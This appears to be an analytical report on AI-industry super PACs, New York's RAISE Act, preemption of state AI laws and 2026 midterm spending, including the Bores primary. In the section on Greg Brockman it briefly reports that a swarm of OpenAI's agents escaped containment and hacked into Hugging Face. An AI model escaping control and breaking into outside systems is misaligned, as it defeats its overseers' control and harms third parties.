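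The charge of being "uninformed" is hard to defend. Bores said he had sent two drafts to all the major developers and asked for corrections. As for "politically motivated", he wrote that most Republicans and nearly every Democrat in the legislature had voted for the bill.

The "patchwork" charge was fair in November, because California had adopted SB 53 in September and New York's bill was stricter. But Hochul removed most of the difference a month later. Phillips-Robins and Singer found that the final New York law copies much of SB 53's text, including its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The law also lets New York accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's own rules.

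Some differences remain. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. A company can satisfy both deadlines by meeting the shorter one. New York also created an office that can add its own disclosure requirements.

The Tech Oversight Project (2025) celebrated the signing of the RAISE Act as a victory over "big-money opposition from Big Tech super PACs", although the industry had got much of what it wanted. By June 2026 Leading the Future had endorsed the act, according to Transformer, after spending millions against the man who wrote it. The law had become much milder, so the endorsement doesn't necessarily contradict the network's earlier opposition. But the network had chosen the act as its example of a harmful state law, and it no longer regards the act as harmful.

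### Startups and the cost of fifty different rules

The RAISE Act puts no duties on an ordinary startup, which does not train models large enough for the law to cover. If the startup builds its product on Claude or GPT, the duties fall on Anthropic or OpenAI. The possible exception is a startup that raises billions of dollars to train a frontier model (one of the most advanced) before it has much revenue. The bill as passed would have covered such a company in full, but the signed law exempts it from the strictest duties.

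Opponents argued that smaller companies would suffer anyway. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, industry associations and free-market groups wrote that testing requirements and annual audits would keep "upstart model developers" out of the market. They also objected that the bill held developers responsible for other people's misuse of their models, which might lead developers to restrict what startups could build. But they were writing about an earlier draft, and the final law omits that draft's audits and its ban on risky releases. Their strongest remaining objection is that New York would in effect regulate developers across the country, who didn't elect its legislature.

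*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used several AI models to estimate from the bill's text how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart acknowledged that this method is rough, and the version of the bill he used still required audits. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to about $560,000, or roughly 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the strictest duties.

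His objection to the bill's purpose is more serious than his objection to its cost. He argued that the real danger is access to weapons materials, and that filters and monitoring around a model prevent misuse better than making the model itself safe. But the law lets developers choose their own methods, so they can describe such filters in the required plan.

The patchwork argument is much stronger for other kinds of AI law. Suppose a ten-person company sells hiring software in every state. One state may require it to test for discrimination, another may require it to notify applicants, and a third may define "artificial intelligence" so broadly that an old sorting formula counts. The company needs legal advice on each law, which costs it as much as it would cost Google, but Google can spread the expense over millions of customers. A single federal rule would help the small company more than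 Google, even if the rule were fairly strict.

R Street's figure of more than 1,000 measures is a count of proposals, and far fewer became law. Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded in February 2026 that the feared patchwork of state laws had "largely not come to pass". At that time, two states had enacted safety laws for frontier models, and legislators in Michigan and Utah had introduced bills that overlapped with California's. Illinois lawmakers later passed SB 315. Phillips-Robins and Singer's evidence is strongest for frontier laws, and they allowed that a patchwork might still emerge on subjects such as discrimination and child safety. Laws on those subjects are the most likely to apply to startups, but Moffatt and Vlasto used a frontier law as their example.

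### What the "national framework" contains

The network wants a national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws. A week after the statement against Bores, it launched a $10 million campaign for one, with television and online advertisements and a plan for 10,000 calls to congressional offices in the first week, Newsio reported. Bores told CNBC the same day that he also wanted a federal standard eventually, but he objected to stopping the states before Congress had "solved the problem". The two sides also disagreed about how strict the federal standard should be.

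To show public support, Build American AI announced in February 2026 that it had signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates" through online petitions and digital outreach, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters*. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* then found from Google and Meta data that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on ads to collect the names, a little over a dollar each. The ads asked people to help "beat China" and keep jobs at home. Most of the names probably belong to real people, but clicking on such an ad is poor evidence that someone wants Congress to override state law. Transformer noted that the other side also chooses flattering labels. Public First Action says it is fighting "Big Tech", though its only disclosed donor was Anthropic.

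Transformer's more important criticism was that the network had "never presented concrete details" of its national standard. Lines such as "Congress must act now" in some advertisements made the group look like a champion of regulation. But apart from the privacy policy, the only mention of regulation that Transformer could find on the group's website was a form letter asking legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

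The later endorsements of the RAISE Act and SB 315 are the best indication of what the network wants in a federal framework. OpenAI has proposed using those two laws and SB 53 as the model for federal legislation. If the network wants the same, its framework would require safety plans and incident reports nationwide. In October 2026 Hunt told Reuters only that the network wanted "a strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework".

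### Preemption in Congress and the White House

Congress rejected two attempts to bar state AI laws in 2025. Trump then issued an executive order in December that promised federal rules and draft legislation, and directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard that would override state laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubted that the commission had the legal power to do so. A leaked draft named SB 53 as a burdensome law, but the published order left it out.

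In 2026 lawmakers began to pair preemption of state laws with federal requirements for AI developers. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). TechNet, an association of technology executives, welcomed the draft as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

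Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That blocking power is far stricter than anything in the signed RAISE Act. The network usually complains about differing state rules and delay together. A group that objected only to the differing rules would have good reason to support the draft, but one that objected to delay would not.

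State AI laws were still in force at the start of December 2026. Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterm elections would not end the patchwork but could bring a federal standard.

### Brockman's call for safeguards

Greg Brockman's position makes the missing details matter more. OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents escaped containment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brockman and five other technology executives later signed Trump's voluntary safety agreement, which commits their companies to work with "independent auditors" and to keep their AI from hacking systems in unintended ways. Rozen pointed out that Brockman also gave money to Leading the Future, which was spending on at least 48 congressional races. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance accused industry leaders of "lip service to regulation".

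Brockman wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation", and a donor can sincerely want federal safeguards while opposing fifty different sets of state rules. But a company can back out of a voluntary agreement, and a federal law needs votes in Congress. Among the candidates the network has supported, Rozen found that Andy Barr of Kentucky favored blocking state AI laws, and that Julia Letlow of Louisiana and Amanda McKinney of Washington State opposed "heavy-handed" regulation. Those positions don't commit them to voting for the independent audits that Brockman accepted for OpenAI.

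## What did its election advertisements say, and how did voters respond?

Leading the Future's 2026 advertisements for or against candidates often didn't mention AI, although the group talks to politicians and journalists about China, jobs and the patchwork of state laws.

### One network, two views of Trump

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), published by the investigative group Bellingcat, analyzes more than 300 online video campaigns for and against midterm candidates, with examples from Google's public archive of political ads. Leading the Future had given $20 million each to the super PACs Think Big and American Mission. In Utah, Think Big told voters they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a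 "MAGA warrior".

A group that wants allies in both parties has an obvious reason to campaign this way. But neither ad mentioned AI, so voters could not learn from them what either man would do about it.

Public First Action's affiliates also ran ads that sounded friendly to Trump or critical of him, depending on the audience. In Texas, Defending Our Values advertised for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy for the Democrat Colin Allred. Neither ad mentioned AI.

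By the year's first primaries, in Texas and North Carolina, no ad from either network had mentioned AI, according to NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*. Think Big was spending more than $1 million each on Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, two former members of Congress from Illinois. Its ads praised them for votes such as the one for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. In North Carolina, Public First spent more than $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee. People in her district were arguing about a proposed data center, and her challenger wanted to stop construction. The ad presented Foushee as a fighter against immigration raids and Trump.

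Even when one industry-funded ad brought up jobs, it didn't mention AI. It praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for fighting for local jobs and standing up to drug companies, according to a June report on ArcaMax.

Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, told NBC News that the group used a questionnaire and candidates' public records to find the most "pro-innovation" ones, and that the AI debate was "still in its infancy". The network therefore chose candidates for their positions on AI, even when its ads were about something else. Brad Carson of Public First told NBC News that voters cared more about the cost of living and corruption, which were "inseparable from AI". If he believes that, his group could have made the connection in its ads. NBC News pointed out that groups concerned with Israel, cryptocurrency and the environment have long campaigned on whatever issue moves voters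 most.

It is also hard to find out who makes the network's ads. A Campaign Legal Center complaint alleges that Think Big and American Mission each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that both companies were registered on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses.

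### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two networks' most expensive contest was in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is so Democratic that the June 23 primary would effectively choose his successor. Leading the Future had already promised to spend against one of the candidates, Alex Bores, over the RAISE Act.

Its ads attacked him over immigration instead. Bores had been a data scientist at Palantir, which supplies software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. In one Think Big ad quoted by NBC News, a narrator said that "Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE". This was misleading, because Bores had left Palantir during Trump's first term, and he says he left because of its work for ICE. Leading the Future's own supporters included Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded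 Palantir.

By June, Think Big was also attacking Bores over his backers. During a televised debate, it ran an ad that called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests (Izaguirre, 2026). Josh Vlasto, the network's co-leader, made the same argument in an Associated Press article carried by Newsday, saying that Anthropic and the "dark-money groups it funds" were trying to send Bores to Congress. Groups that Anthropic partly funded were spending millions to support him, though Vlasto's own organization got nearly all its money from four people in technology.

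This charge spread further than any of the network's policy claims. Micah Lasher, a state legislator and Bores's main rival, told the debate audience that Bores was telling only half the story about AI money. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, called the race a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

Bores's supporters responded by attacking the donors. The narrator of a Jobs and Democracy ad blamed "right-wing billionaires" who "prop up ICE raids". Another ad, shown during the debate, used a robotic voice that introduced itself as an AI super PAC built to destroy Bores. AI thus appeared in the campaign's advertising mainly as something for voters to dislike.

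### Did the attacks help him?

In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. Izaguirre also thought the spending seemed to elevate Bores, who could present himself as the man the industry feared. Bores told Sledge that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

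Calvin campaigns for AI safety laws and has reason to want this to be true. His account also omits that Bores's backers outspent Leading the Future by roughly two to one. Their ads would have made Bores better known even if Think Big had stayed out of the race. The attacks may have helped him chiefly by persuading other people to spend money defending him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, said he contributed because of threats to make examples of candidates like Bores.

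Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores finished second. Lasher also supported AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and backed a moratorium on building data centers. On election night he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). He then promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

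It is unclear whether Leading the Future's spending caused Bores's defeat. Lasher was the favorite, with Nadler's endorsement and $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York City. When Axios asked Vlasto about the result, he did not celebrate it but said the network would keep backing candidates who favored a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

Carson had already told the Associated Press that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "We win either way". This fairly described the two candidates' positions, but if either result was a win, it is hard to see why his side needed to spend so much.

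Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. On this account, a legislator who writes AI rules without consulting the industry can expect Leading the Future to attack, and one who leads on safety can expect Public First to help. If he is right, the ads could succeed without changing any voter's mind about AI. It is hard to tell whether the threat worked, because the evidence would be bills that legislators quietly decided not to write.

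### Why the spending totals differ

Published spending figures for the Bores race vary mainly because writers counted different groups on different dates. Four days before the vote, the Associated Press reported $7.6 million spent against Bores and more than $10 million for him, plus $3.5 million that Larsen had pledged. Three days after the vote, Rogelberg reported $8 million against him and $19 million for him, with the second figure covering every super PAC on the safety side. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, put Leading the Future's spending at $8.1 million and Public First's alone at about $15 million. Adding Larsen's pledge to Public First's spending gives $18.5 million, close to Rogelberg's figure. Sledge counted only the two networks and reported a combined $21.3 million, about $2 million less than Stan's figures add up to. Sledge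 and Stan may have used different filings.

National totals need the same care because they cover different groups and periods. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Stan reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million over the whole election, across 68 House and Senate seats. The $250 million total in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) includes about $170 million spent by cryptocurrency super PACs.

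By the time of Koltai's study, Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, but $40 million of that went to Think Big and American Mission, which then bought the ads. Adding up the spending of all three committees therefore counts the transferred money twice.

### The general election

After the primaries, the AI groups mostly avoided close races. A few days before the election, Sledge compared campaign finance records with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, according to Bot Mutiny. Stan put the final amount at about $10 million, most of it spent on safe seats.

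Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centers and feared for their jobs. He may be right, but a lobby also has good reason to back a candidate in a safe seat, who will almost certainly be in Congress when AI bills come up. Leading the Future had also reported no new donations for three months, which is reason enough to spend carefully.

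Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million to support the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, by Stan's count. White, writing a day earlier, put the figure at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

In North Carolina's first district, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary. In the general election, Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that some OpenAI employees support, spent $612,000 against her, and she lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. One of the ads attacked Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026).

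Stan reported that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First's own results were mixed. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican incumbent in Colorado, who lost. But it also spent $960,000 to support Rhett Marques in an Alabama Republican primary, and he lost in November even though new district lines favored his party. According to a Fortune tally that Stan cited, most Republicans funded by either AI camp lost in the closest races. Voters who wanted to punish opponents of AI regulation would have had little reason to reject Public First's Republicans too.

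The simplest explanation for Graham's loss is that 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, including those in South Carolina and Kansas, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). Graham could have lost even without Leading the Future's involvement.

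### What voters thought of AI

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited anger over data centers with helping Democrats. The best evidence of that anger is that data centers lost nearly every local ballot measure about them. Those votes reflect opinion on data centers more directly than a Senate race does, but such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. In Utah's Republican primary in June, Representative Blake Moore declined to oppose a huge proposed data center and beat a challenger who had tried to make it a central issue.

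Polls suggest that many people dislike AI but few base their vote on it. Rogelberg cited an NBC News poll from March 2026 in which 57% of voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. She also cited Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, which asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue.

We can't tell from either finding whether voters accept the network's case against state laws. Someone who thinks AI is more dangerous than useful could want Congress to override the states, believing that one strict national law would be safer than fifty weak ones, and might also want to beat China. The Blue Rose ranking does help explain why both networks advertised on other subjects, since an ad about the 29th most important issue is unlikely to win many votes in a primary.

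Democratic campaigns found the subject more useful as the year went on. Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran ads about "tech accountability", compared with two such ads between 2020 and 2024. It argued that campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so many must have found that this one worked. But the category includes an ad linking Nevada's governor to Elon Musk and other Trump donors, and another about tax breaks for Meta. It is so broad that the count is better evidence of hostility to technology billionaires than of support for AI safety laws.

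### What wins and losses can measure

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods Leading the Future copied, said after the election that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group could match the record in those 74 races by picking the favorites, without spending any money.

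The losses are also a poor test of the network's arguments. If a Manhattan voter turned against Bores after seeing the ad about ICE, that vote would count as a success for Leading the Future. But the voter would have heard nothing about China or the patchwork, and may well have switched to Lasher, who wanted much the same AI laws. In South Carolina, a lifelong Democrat's vote for Andrews would count as a failure for the network, even if that person agreed with all of its policy.

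To find out whether the arguments persuade voters, a researcher would have to show the arguments to some voters chosen at random, show the others something unrelated, and ask both groups about a specific law. The results would also depend on whether the voters heard the other side's reply and knew who had paid for the message.
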